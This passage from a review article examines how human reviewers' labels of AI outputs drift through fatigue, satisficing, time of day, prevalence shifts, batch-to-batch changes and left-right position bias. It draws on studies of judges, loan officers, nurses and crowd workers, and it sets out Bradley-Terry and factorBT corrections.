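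Lower grades could also mean that graders had become better at spotting mistakes. Pei and colleagues tried to test this by counting students' complaints, and found more about assignments graded late in the sequence, even among students with similar scores. This may not reflect a fall in quality, because the order of grading comes from the last time someone changed a grade. If a grader corrected a grade after a complaint, the assignment would appear later in the sequence. Comparing surname groups largely avoids this problem. Under alphabetical grading, students with surnames from A to E complained less, but complaints from students from U to Z showed no statistically significant rise.

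These trends run in different directions for different tasks. Later tweets got fewer flags and later mammograms fewer recalls, but later assignments got lower grades. Developers therefore can't correct labels on the assumption that tired reviewers become lenient. The effect of position may also differ between items. Pei and colleagues mention a crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady in which the link between position and rating was inconsistent across items.

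### Collapses and recoveries

An average change of a few points can reflect everyone changing slightly or a few people changing a lot. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied individual reviewers in CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 online reviewers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The photographs have known answers, so the researchers could follow each person's accuracy through a session. Average accuracy was 94.9%.

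Only 18 reviewers, or 0.7%, became more than 10 percentage points less accurate between the first and second hundred photographs. If every reviewer had a constant accuracy of about 95%, chance alone would produce only one or two such drops, so most of the 18 probably did become less accurate. Harder images do not explain the declines, because other people remained accurate on the same photographs. Nine of the 18 still passed the dataset's attention checks.

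Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 to simulate changing reviewers for a system that decides when to consult a human:

- Reviewer 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply.
- Reviewer 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy between roughly the 100th and 120th photographs, then returned to the original level.
- Reviewer 54 improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

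These are the clearest examples from a group that the researchers had already selected for declining, so they don't show what a typical session looks like. They also leave out anyone who improved by a similar amount. But they show why a straight line can mislead. Reviewer 1004's session average would make them look mildly careless throughout, when nearly all the errors may fall in a block of about 20 labels. Sorting photographs is quick and easy, so the small number of collapses may not hold for reviewers who spend hours reading long answers.

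### Lapses, shortcuts, learning and contrast

Reviewer 1004's record looks like a lapse, a temporary loss of attention. Psychologists disagree about why lapses become more common over time. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one group of theories in which a demanding task uses up limited mental resources, and another in which a monotonous task bores people until their minds wander. In one experiment, performance declined when mental load was low or high but stayed steady when it was moderate, although later studies haven't always replicated this result.

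Reviewers can also keep reading but put in less effort. Survey researchers use the term satisficing for settling on a good enough answer instead of weighing all the options. A labeller might give the usual label unless something obviously contradicts it. If the usual label is "not offensive", flags become rarer, as Beck and colleagues found. A tired grader might instead take off marks without looking for reasons to give them back.

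Long runs of identical labels are a possible but weak sign of satisficing. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The average run of the same label grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as labelling on autopilot. But putting the dataset's final labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6, so a modest change in how often the students used each label could produce the increase without any loss of care. The students also worked over about ten weeks, so the increase is little evidence of how judgement changes within a single session.

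Learning can look like fatigue because reviewers speed up with practice as well as when they tire. The Setswana students took about 20 seconds per tweet in training and less than 9 by the sixth batch, but most of this speed-up came early, before their agreement fell. Their agreement was also nearly the same on tweets they labelled quickly as on tweets they labelled slowly. Discarding the fast labels would probably have removed many good ones.

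Reviewers may also learn how common bad outputs are. Instructions full of harmful examples could lead them to expect many at the start of a session, and they flag less often as they see mostly acceptable outputs. Klein and Feltmate describe the same process in vigilance experiments, where observers at first overestimate how often a signal will appear and then adjust. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this as a major reason for the stricter criterion. The adjustment leads to more missed signals, but it may be a sensible response to experience and can happen without tiredness.

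Contrast depends on the neighbouring item instead of the time spent working. A mediocre answer may look good after a terrible one and poor after an excellent one. Assimilation is the reverse effect, in which the judgement of one item carries over to another. Beck and colleagues give the example of an unethical politician who makes other politicians seem less ethical. Pei and colleagues cite a related finding from hiring, that evaluators who had recently been generous were more likely to fail the next candidate.

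If items are in random order, a terrible answer is as likely to come just before the fifth item as before the forty-fifth, so contrast with the previous item can't explain a steady decline across a batch. It can still distort individual labels. In the tweet experiment, all 15 reviewers of a batch saw the tweets in the same order. Any contrast would tend to push their labels for a tweet in the same direction, and averaging those labels would not remove the error. If each reviewer had a new random order, a given tweet would follow a mild tweet for some reviewers and an offensive one for others, and much of the error would cancel out.

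## Time of day, breaks and drift between batches

A long run of decisions may push people towards whichever answer takes the least thought, an effect psychologists call decision fatigue. That answer might be "approve" on an approve-or-reject screen, or the score a reviewer gives most often on a five-point scale. If most reviewers reached the same items late in their shifts, their labels would lean the same way, and averaging them would not remove the bias.

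### Judges and loan officers

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that judges were much more likely to grant parole in the morning or after a food break. They argued that tired judges fell back on the status quo of keeping the prisoner in jail.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) describes two objections. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suggested that the judges may have ordered their cases by difficulty. Glöckner pointed out that approvals took an average of 2.2 minutes longer than rejections. If judges put off long cases until after a break, they would hear mostly short ones just before it, and short cases tended to be rejections. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could inflate the apparent effect of tiredness.

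Later court studies have had mixed results. One study of 39,157 decisions about bail and release before trial found small and inconsistent effects (reviewed in Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*).

Baer and Schnall's own data are less open to these objections. They studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. In each case, a business that was struggling to repay a loan had asked for easier terms. Officers approved 40% of requests, so Baer and Schnall treated rejection as the default. After adjusting for the officer and the risk of the loan, they estimated how often officers would approve one typical request at different hours:

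| Time of decision | Estimated approval rate |
|---|---|
| Before 11:00 | 36.3% |
| 11:00–11:59 | 33.2% |
| 12:00–12:59 | 32.3% |
| 13:00–13:59 | 32.1% |
| 14:00–14:59 | 34.0% |
| 15:00–15:59 | 36.5% |
| 16:00–16:59 | 35.5% |
| 17:00 or later | 32.5% |

Software assigned the cases, so officers couldn't choose easy ones before lunch. Repayment over the next 12 months varied little with the hour of the decision, which suggests that the midday requests weren't unusually risky.

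The link to tiredness is weaker. The bank recorded when officers entered each decision but not when they took breaks. Officers started work between 8:00 and 10:00, so some had worked for only an hour or two when approvals began to fall. The afternoon recovery is consistent with a rest at lunch, but Baer and Schnall couldn't check whether each officer's approvals rose after their own lunch.

They also estimate that the bank would have collected $509,023 more from that month's requests if officers had approved at the early-morning rate all day. This assumes that approval itself made borrowers more likely to repay. Borrowers did repay more often after an approval (53%) than after a rejection (39%), but officers may have approved the more reliable ones for reasons not in the bank's records. The data are therefore stronger evidence that decisions changed around midday than that they got worse.

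### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

Researchers can easily mistake chance patterns for decision fatigue because so many patterns would count as evidence for it. Tired people might take longer over each case because they think slowly, or less time because they skip steps. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* by using a registered report, in which a journal accepts the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers see the data.

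They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. After each call, a nurse rated how urgently the patient needed to see someone in person, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The researchers reasoned that tired nurses would gather less information and rely more on what they already expected, which led to two hypotheses:

- Tired nurses would more often give their personal default, the rating they most often gave to that type of call.
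- Tired nurses would give higher ratings on average, because sending a doubtful case to a doctor is safe and saves further questions.

Andersson and colleagues' main comparison used the hours after 13:00, when morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had by then worked for an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and handled about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool, in an order close to random, and most nurses worked both kinds of shift. The comparison was therefore between tired and fresh nurses judging similar cases at the same time of day.

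The second comparison looked at busy periods before and after a break. It included a break of 8 to 40 minutes only if the nurse took at least five calls before and five after, with no more than five minutes between calls. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps in the call records, so some "breaks" may have been time spent on paperwork.

They summarised the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 22 for no difference means that the data are 22 times more probable if tiredness has no effect than if it has the predicted effect.

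| Comparison | Measure | Estimated effect of being tired | 95% interval | Bayes factor for no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End or start of shift | Odds of default rating | × 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| End or start of shift | Urgency, in points | +0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 | 22 |
| Before or after break | Odds of default rating | × 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Before or after break | Urgency, in points | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.03 | 48 |

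The Bayes factors make the case against decision fatigue look stronger than it is. They depend on how large an effect the researchers would expect if tiredness mattered. Andersson and colleagues allowed for such a wide range of effects that most of the probability fell on differences larger than the whole urgency scale, which makes a small real effect look like no effect. With the narrower range from their own sample-size planning, the Bayes factor of 22 would drop to about 3.

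The intervals are a better guide because they show which effect sizes the nurse study can rule out. Persson and Tinghög, two members of the team, had earlier reported that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled operations for about 40% of patients at the start of a half-day shift and 20% at the end. The nurse study aimed to detect an effect half that size, and its intervals rule out an effect that large but not smaller ones. If a fresh nurse gave the default rating to half of calls, a tired one could, within those intervals, give it to anywhere from 48.5% to 54.5%. The midday dip in loan approvals was about four percentage points, so the two studies are compatible.

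### Why the hour misleads

Andersson and colleagues could not have identified decision fatigue from time of day alone, because the callers also change over the day. Local clinics close in the evening, for example, and people with minor problems may wait until morning. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight, a rise that would look like decision fatigue if the change in callers were ignored.

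Comparing nurses on overlapping shifts helps to separate these explanations. Between about 13:30 and 16:00, average urgency rose by 0.18 points after adjusting for nurses' shifts. If two more hours of work had caused that rise, nurses who had worked six hours longer than those just arriving should have rated calls about half a point higher. The difference was only 0.07 points, so most of the afternoon rise probably came from changes in the calls.

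People may also choose which tasks to do first. Choudhury and Saravanan's review includes a study of 605,835 company earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. The analysts also tended to cover important firms earlier in the day, so their later forecasts were about different companies.

The same problem can arise in labelling. A developer might send reviewers outputs from a new model at noon, or a vendor might send difficult items to a team that starts work later. Labels would then change over the day partly because the items changed. To isolate the effect of tiredness, the developer would need reviewers at different points in their shifts to judge items from the same pool at the same hour, as the nurses did.

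### How close nursing is to labelling

Like reviewers, the nurses did repetitive but skilled work, judging one case after another on a short scale. However, they took only about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls, whereas the students who labelled Setswana tweets spent 9 to 20 seconds on each. It is also harder to stop listening to a worried caller than to skim a page of text, and the nurses had software to guide them through a patient's symptoms. Reviewers may therefore take shortcuts more readily than the nurses did.

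The study also didn't measure accuracy, because nobody established how urgent each call really was. A tired nurse who rated some calls too high and others too low could give the same average rating as a rested one. Andersson and colleagues' results are good evidence against a large systematic bias in tired people's judgements, but they provide little evidence about random error.

### When bad outputs become rare

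People's standards can also shift when they aren't tired. In experiments reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), participants judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, participants saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they objected to innocuous ones. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

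If reviewers behave the same way, they will flag milder outputs as a model becomes safer. Suppose the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 5% between two versions of a model, but reviewers also flag another 3% of all answers, which they would previously have passed. The flag rate then falls only to 8%, which hides more than half of the improvement.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) describe many other experiments that found the opposite, with people missing more targets when targets are rare because they become stricter about what counts as one. Radiologists looking for cancer and airport staff looking for weapons show this effect.

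The direction may depend on whether people are told when they are wrong. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, abnormal cells that can indicate leukaemia, from images of white blood cells. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images and a fifth of the next 240. Each participant did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without.

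With feedback, both groups adopted a stricter criterion when blast cells became rare, although the professionals shifted theirs less. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance their two kinds of error. When targets become rare, people learn from feedback that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they report fewer targets. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. Sensitivity mostly stayed the same with or without feedback.

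This experiment therefore did not reproduce the widening that Levari and colleagues found. Lyu and colleagues think widening is more reliable when the standard is vague, as with an ethical judgement, than when there is a clearer right answer. Labels such as "harmful" or "unhelpful" are probably closer to the vague end. Of three earlier experiments on matching faces without feedback, one found a looser criterion, one found a small change in that direction and one found no significant change.

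The criterion also carried over from one block of images to the next. When half the cells were blasts, novices who began without feedback had an average c of 0.04, while those who had just finished the feedback condition, which ended with blasts being rare, had a c of 0.89. At a d′ of 0.7, close to the novices' average, this means catching 29% of blast cells instead of 62%. The second group didn't adjust over the 120 images, presumably because they had no sign that blasts had become common again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, also found that people stayed stricter after a block with feedback and few targets.

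Developers run the risk that labels on one batch depend on the batch before it. A reviewer who has spent a week on mostly safe outputs, with regular feedback, may miss many unsafe ones when the next batch comes from a worse model. However, participants in these experiments received feedback after every answer, and reviewers who receive it only occasionally may be less affected by the previous batch.

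### Changes between batches

Some changes in labels are deliberate. If a developer rewrites the guidelines so that medical advice without a warning counts as unsafe, reviewers can correctly label the same answer "safe" in March and "unsafe" in April. A model trained on both labels still receives contradictory examples.

Reviewers can also change their standards without new instructions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase, in two batches of 500 on different days, and marked those that annoyed them. They did not know which paper each use came from.

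The second reviewer marked 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so the change looks like a jump between sessions rather than a gradual effect of boredom or tiredness. The first reviewer's rate barely changed, from 11.5% to 11.6%.

The evidence for the jump is modest. Reviewers labelled about 14 of 250 uses as annoying in the first batch and 40 of 400 in the second, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. They also labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first, which may have changed what they noticed. The first batch also had more uses from 2019 papers, and 100 from papers that used the phrase exceptionally often. But the 2026 uses behind these two rates came from the same kinds of sample in the same proportions, so the difference in mix could have affected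 the rates only by changing which other uses the reviewers saw around them.

A later session on new material suggests that reviewers can drift in different directions. The first reviewer, who reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, marked 17.9% of uses from 2026 papers as annoying. The second marked 5.0%, slightly below their starting rate. Correcting both reviewers for the same trend would have made at least one set of labels worse.

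Hidden repeats could not have revealed the jump, because each repeat came from the same batch as the original and the two labels usually reflected the same standard. Zamaraeva and colleagues showed each reviewer 40 items a second time in each batch, and the second reviewer gave the same label 84% of the time.

If each batch had come from a different model, a jump of this size would make the second model seem to produce nearly twice as many bad outputs as the first, even if the two were equally good. Annoyance is a matter of taste, though, and labels with clearer definitions may drift less.

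### Labelling close together in time

The three students who labelled tweets in Setswana agreed less as the project went on. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was closely related to how far apart in time the students had labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
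| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

They suggest that students who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations, and that these later diverge. If so, tighter schedules would produce better labels.

The figures don't establish this, because long gaps were most common in the later batches. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that changed over the project could produce the same pattern. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the fifth batch coincided with university deadlines and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread out their work and also taken less care. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate these explanations.

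Drift also doesn't easily explain the shape of the decline. Agreement drops sharply between gaps of under a minute and gaps of up to an hour, then stays level for gaps of up to a day. Standards are unlikely to diverge that much in minutes. The students labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, so they must have worked through long stretches of the list in step. They couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting together and talking about the tweets. If so, their labels were not independent, and the 0.98 partly reflects their conversation.

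Agreement would also miss any drift that the students shared, such as all three gradually becoming quicker to call a tweet negative.

### A hypothesis about strain

Shared working conditions could cause that kind of common drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that reviewers under prolonged stress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They call such a change in the reviewer a rater state shift. They outline a plan for testing the hypothesis but haven't measured a shift.

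Their argument starts with two quantities: f, the share of labels that come from strained reviewers, and δ, the amount by which strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer. The overall chance of choosing that answer rises by f × δ. As an illustration, if 20% of labels come from strained reviewers and strain raises the chance by 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting answer. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove the extra three points.

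Reviewers who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the consequences with a standard formula for grouped data, in which n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members:

effective number of reviewers = total number / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 reviewers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the 1,000 provide as much information as 48 independent reviewers. The correlation makes the three-point shift harder to measure precisely, but doesn't make it larger. Nobody has measured the correlation among reviewers who compare AI outputs.

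The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators, who have reported repeated exposure to violent material, high daily volumes and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Some of these reviewers may also moderate content, and some prompts concern abuse or self-harm, but how often either happens is unknown.

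Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for preferences that drift within a session, differ by topic, or jump for many reviewers at once when guidelines change. A jump of this kind would be weak evidence of strain, because reviewers who followed the new guidelines would also change together. The jump would be more informative if it also appeared on items the new guidelines didn't affect. They accept that their hypothesis would be weaker if the drift disappeared after adjustment for topic, model version and guideline changes.

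Four of their five predictions concern how finished models behave. For example, they expect affected models to be unusually comforting to distressed users but not when answering neutral questions. A company could also produce that pattern on purpose, so finding it would not show that strained reviewers were the cause. The fifth prediction is that a reviewer's preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Testing it requires individual reviewers' labels and records of what each had read, which only developers and their vendors are likely to hold.

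## Left or right: position bias when two outputs are compared

Position bias can affect a rested reviewer with a steady standard, and researchers noticed it long before anyone compared chatbot answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) made famous an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings displayed side by side. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by about four to one, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. Philosophers still argue about what this shows about self-knowledge, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), for example, disputes the usual conclusion that people's reports of how they decide are untrustworthy. Either way, a developer is unlikely to discover position bias by asking reviewers about it.

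Position bias also affects paired product tests in market research, in which a person tries two products one after the other and says which is better. R. L. Day published a paper on this in 1969. Lists of survey answers show a similar effect. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, from the research firm Ipsos, cites a 1951 finding that an answer gained an average of six percentage points near the top of a list and two near the bottom, compared with the middle.

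The favoured position varies between studies. Shoppers who looked at the stockings from left to right preferred the last pair, but Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues found a large advantage for the first wine when people tasted two to five (*Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*). We can't infer from these results which side, if any, reviewers of AI outputs will favour.

### How reviewers read two answers

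Reviewers who read the left answer first may favour it, either because they judge the other answer against it or because they settle for it as soon as it seems good enough. They could also favour the right answer, because they read it last and it is fresher in their memory. Some reviewers may habitually click the same side whenever they can't see a difference. This habit would affect only close pairs, and the side could differ from person to person.

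De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read pairs of chatbot answers before choosing between them. They recruited 300 people online to compare 10 pairs each, with three people per pair. All the text was blurred, and participants had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Software randomised which answer was on the left.

Participants often didn't finish reading an answer. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Reading order could affect how much they skipped, since someone who has already found a good answer may stop reading the other one early. However, De Langis and colleagues compare skipping between chosen and rejected answers, not between left and right ones.

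In 54% of trials, participants went back to something they had already read. In 74% of those trials, the last answer they returned to was the one they chose. This could be a recency effect, but de Langis and colleagues suggest that participants had already made up their minds and were checking their choice.

Participants showed no overall preference for either side (p = 0.593). If that test used all of the roughly 2,940 usable trials, the split was within about half a percentage point of even, and a true preference of more than two or three points is unlikely. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 59% of the time, so the pairs were hard enough to give a habit of picking one side when unsure many chances to appear.

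Uncovering text with a mouse is slow and may make people read more carefully than they would on an ordinary screen, so the result may not apply there. An even split can also hide individual habits if some people favor the left output and others favor the right.

### Measurements on AI outputs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a lean toward the second answer in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They aimed to have three to five reviewers for each pair of answers. Each reviewer scored both answers separately, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option to call a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and rounded the result. The second answer came out ahead in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. In the remaining pairs, the average rounded to zero, so neither answer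 came out ahead.

Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case reviewers were right to prefer them, or that reviewers may have favoured the answer they saw last. In the separate helpfulness scores, the second answer also scored higher more often, in 39.3% of pairs compared with 33.9% for the first. We would expect this if the second answers were better, but position could also have influenced the scores. Showing the same pairs in both orders would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

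Most of the gap comes from pairs in which reviewers rated one answer only slightly better, where the second won 18.5% to 14.8%. Among stronger verdicts, the split was almost even, at 23.1% to 21.7%. If much stronger models had written the second answers, those answers should have won more of the stronger verdicts too. The pattern fits a habit of choosing the second answer in close calls, though it could also arise if the slightly better of two closely matched models appeared second more often.

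In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed 75 reviewers 750 pairs of answers in both orders. In 20% of pairs, the reviewer chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer after the swap. Choosing at random would produce this result in about 50% of pairs, 25% for each position.

Koo and colleagues' table gives only the larger of the two human rates, but measuring position bias requires both. If reviewers chose the first position twice in 20% of pairs and the second position twice in 19%, they were inconsistent but had almost no position bias. If the second rate was 2%, they had a strong bias. The published figure fits both cases, so it is weak evidence that people have a position bias.

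*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer result. Workers in India used smartphones to compare chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. They could declare a tie, and they had to explain each choice aloud. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, so even if position caused every change, it decided fewer than one in ten of these pairs. Workers showed no particular preference for either position.

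That consistency is well above that of individual reviewers, who repeat their own verdicts two-thirds to four-fifths of the time. Watts and colleagues took the majority vote of three workers on each pair, which removes some random error. Their 30 models also varied greatly in quality, and some produced gibberish, so the outputs in many pairs probably weren't close in quality.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme preference. Programmers using a code-editor extension saw two AI completions, one above the other, and chose the top one 86% of the time. The order was randomised, so better code at the top can't explain this. However, users pressed Tab for the top completion and Shift+Tab for the bottom one, so the figure combines the effects of position and an easier keystroke.

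Chi and colleagues doubt that users were pressing Tab by reflex, because users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion. Those who chose the bottom one took 9 seconds, and longer when the two completions were similar. Similarity did not slow those who chose the top one. Many users may therefore have accepted the top completion once it looked usable, without comparing it closely with the other. These users were working on their own code and were not paid to compare completions, so 86% is a poor guide to what paid reviewers do.

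### Adding the side of the screen to the Bradley-Terry model

If the data include the side on which each output appeared, a developer can allow for position bias by adding one number, b, to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(left chosen) = σ(r_left − r_right + b)

A positive b means reviewers favour the left output, and a negative b means they favour the right. When b is zero, this is the ordinary model.

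Suppose reviewers choose the left-hand output 52.5% of the time when the two are equally good. The lean in HelpSteer2-Preference was about this large if we split the undecided pairs evenly, but it was towards the second answer. The quality scores cancel out, so σ(b) = 0.525 and b = ln(0.525 / 0.475), or about 0.10. Many leaderboards multiply Bradley-Terry scores by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, to convert them to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, being on the left is worth about 17 points.

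If one model is always on the left, a calculation without b gives that model all 17 points. If software chooses the sides at random, the advantage almost disappears. For example, if an output's true score is 0.5 higher than its rival's, reviewers choose it σ(0.6) = 64.6% of the time when it is on the left and σ(0.4) = 59.9% when it is on the right. The average is 62.2%, compared with 62.25% without bias.

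Random placement is less effective against a large bias. If we treat the 86% from Copilot Arena as the split between equally good completions, b is about 1.8. A completion that is better by 0.5 then wins 91% of the time at the top and 21% at the bottom, for an average of 56%.

| True difference in score | No bias | b = 0.1, better output always on the favoured side | b = 0.1, random sides | b = 1.8, random sides |
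|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal outputs) | 50.0% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% | 88.0% | 76.4% |

In the last column, the better output still wins most comparisons, so the ranking is correct, but the outputs look closer in quality than they are. A calculation without b would estimate the difference of 0.5 as 0.25. Researchers who only counted wins would also need about four times as many votes to distinguish that difference from chance. Blunch, in *Position Bias in Multiple-Choice Questions* (1984), likewise argued that rotating the answers in a survey does not eliminate position bias.

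Researchers who rank models don't always include a term for position. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people play two AI-built games and vote for the better one, randomises the order but uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Chi and colleagues do the same. By contrast, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chatbot leaderboard whose formula has a fixed intercept, which serves the same purpose as b. The report doesn't give the size of the intercept, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favoured one side.

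Ties need a further term. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which asks people to compare different placements of adverts in chatbot answers, uses this version:

P(A preferred) = v_A e^δ / (v_A e^δ + v_B + ν√(v_A v_B e^δ))

Here v = e^r, where r is the quality score, δ corresponds to b, and ν measures how readily people declare a tie. If A and B are equally good, A's wins divided by B's wins equals e^δ, whatever ν is. If we treat the undecided pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as ties, the lean is ln(41.6 / 36.5), or 0.13. That is 23 Elo points, a third more than the estimate from splitting those pairs evenly.

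### Estimating position bias for each reviewer

A single b describes the average reviewer. If half of the reviewers lean left and the other half lean right to the same degree, b will be zero even though position still decides some of their labels. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, address this with a model called factorBT, which estimates the bias of each reviewer separately. In a simplified notation, the chance that reviewer k prefers output i to output j is:

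P(i preferred) = w_k × σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − w_k) × σ(x × t_k)

The weight w_k is the share of comparisons that the reviewer judges on quality. In the rest, the reviewer responds only to position, and t_k is how strongly they favour the left. The variable x is 1 if output i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The full model can include other irrelevant features, such as the background design of a web page.

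Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of pairs on quality and has a t of 2. If the outputs are equally good, this reviewer chooses the left one 53.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.88). If one output is better by 3, the reviewer chooses it 94.5% of the time when it is on the left and 86.9% when it is on the right, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. A single b that gave the same 53.8% for equal outputs would predict a drop of only 1.4 points.

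In the formula with b, position slightly shifts the judgement of a reviewer who has compared both outputs, so it rarely changes the choice when one is much better. In factorBT, the reviewer sometimes ignores the outputs altogether, and position can then decide even an easy comparison.

To fit factorBT, software starts with equal quality scores and roughly estimates each reviewer's preference from how often they chose each side. It then adjusts all the numbers to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A reviewer who always chooses left ends up with a low w_k, so their labels have little influence on the quality scores. The software also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, which keeps the scores stable when there are few comparisons.

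Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 judgements by 624 online workers about which of two passages was harder to read. Its ranking matched the passages' known difficulty better than those of four other methods, including the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The researchers then added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones, and only factorBT's accuracy remained stable.

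The findings were more mixed in a test with search results. Half of the simulated workers always chose the page on the left, and the other half always chose pages from the search engine Yandex. FactorBT still identified the better results, but so did CrowdBT, an older method that gives each worker a single reliability score. CrowdBT was also steadier.

Workers who always choose the same side are the easiest to detect. Weaker biases are harder to detect, as a simulation by Bugakova and colleagues shows. With 100 workers making about 40 comparisons each, the estimated strength of the workers' biases had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the true strength. The estimated quality scores were much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. However, the same table reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, about what a random order would achieve under the researchers' formula, so one of these figures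 is probably wrong.

A reviewer who chooses left 52.5% of the time would need to label about 1,500 pairs before that bias could be distinguished from chance, but the workers in the reading test averaged 22 pairs each. When biases are small, a developer will usually learn more by estimating one bias b for all reviewers than by estimating a separate one for each.

### Near-ties and fixed placement

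When people were paid to compare chatbot answers, the measured position bias ranged from none to a few percentage points. A bias of that size will seldom change the winner when one output is clearly better, unless reviewers choose without reading, but it easily can when the outputs are almost equal. On Scale AI's leaderboard in September 2025, only 15 Elo points separated the third model from the seventh. An uncorrected bonus of 17 points would have lifted the seventh model into third place.

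Two versions of the same model may differ even less. Suppose the new version is worse by 0.05 on the Bradley-Terry scale but always appears on the left. With a b of 0.10, it still wins 51.2% of comparisons.

Fixed placement can happen by accident, for example if software always lists models in the same order. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a fixed order led one model judge to select the first of four listed answers 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected without position bias. Watts and colleagues avoided fixed placement with their human reviewers by showing each model equally often as A and as B.

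Even when positions are balanced across a dataset, the label for an individual pair can be biased if all its reviewers see the outputs in the same order. With a b of 0.10 and two equally good outputs, a majority of three reviewers would choose the left one 54% of the time. Showing half of each pair's reviewers the reverse order would largely cancel this out.

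## How approve-or-reject screens sway the decision

A developer can cancel much of the position bias in comparisons by showing each output on both sides. An approve-or-reject screen shows only one output, so there is nothing to swap it with. If "Approve" is always on the left and a reviewer clicks left when unsure, their labels look exactly like those of a reviewer with a lenient standard.

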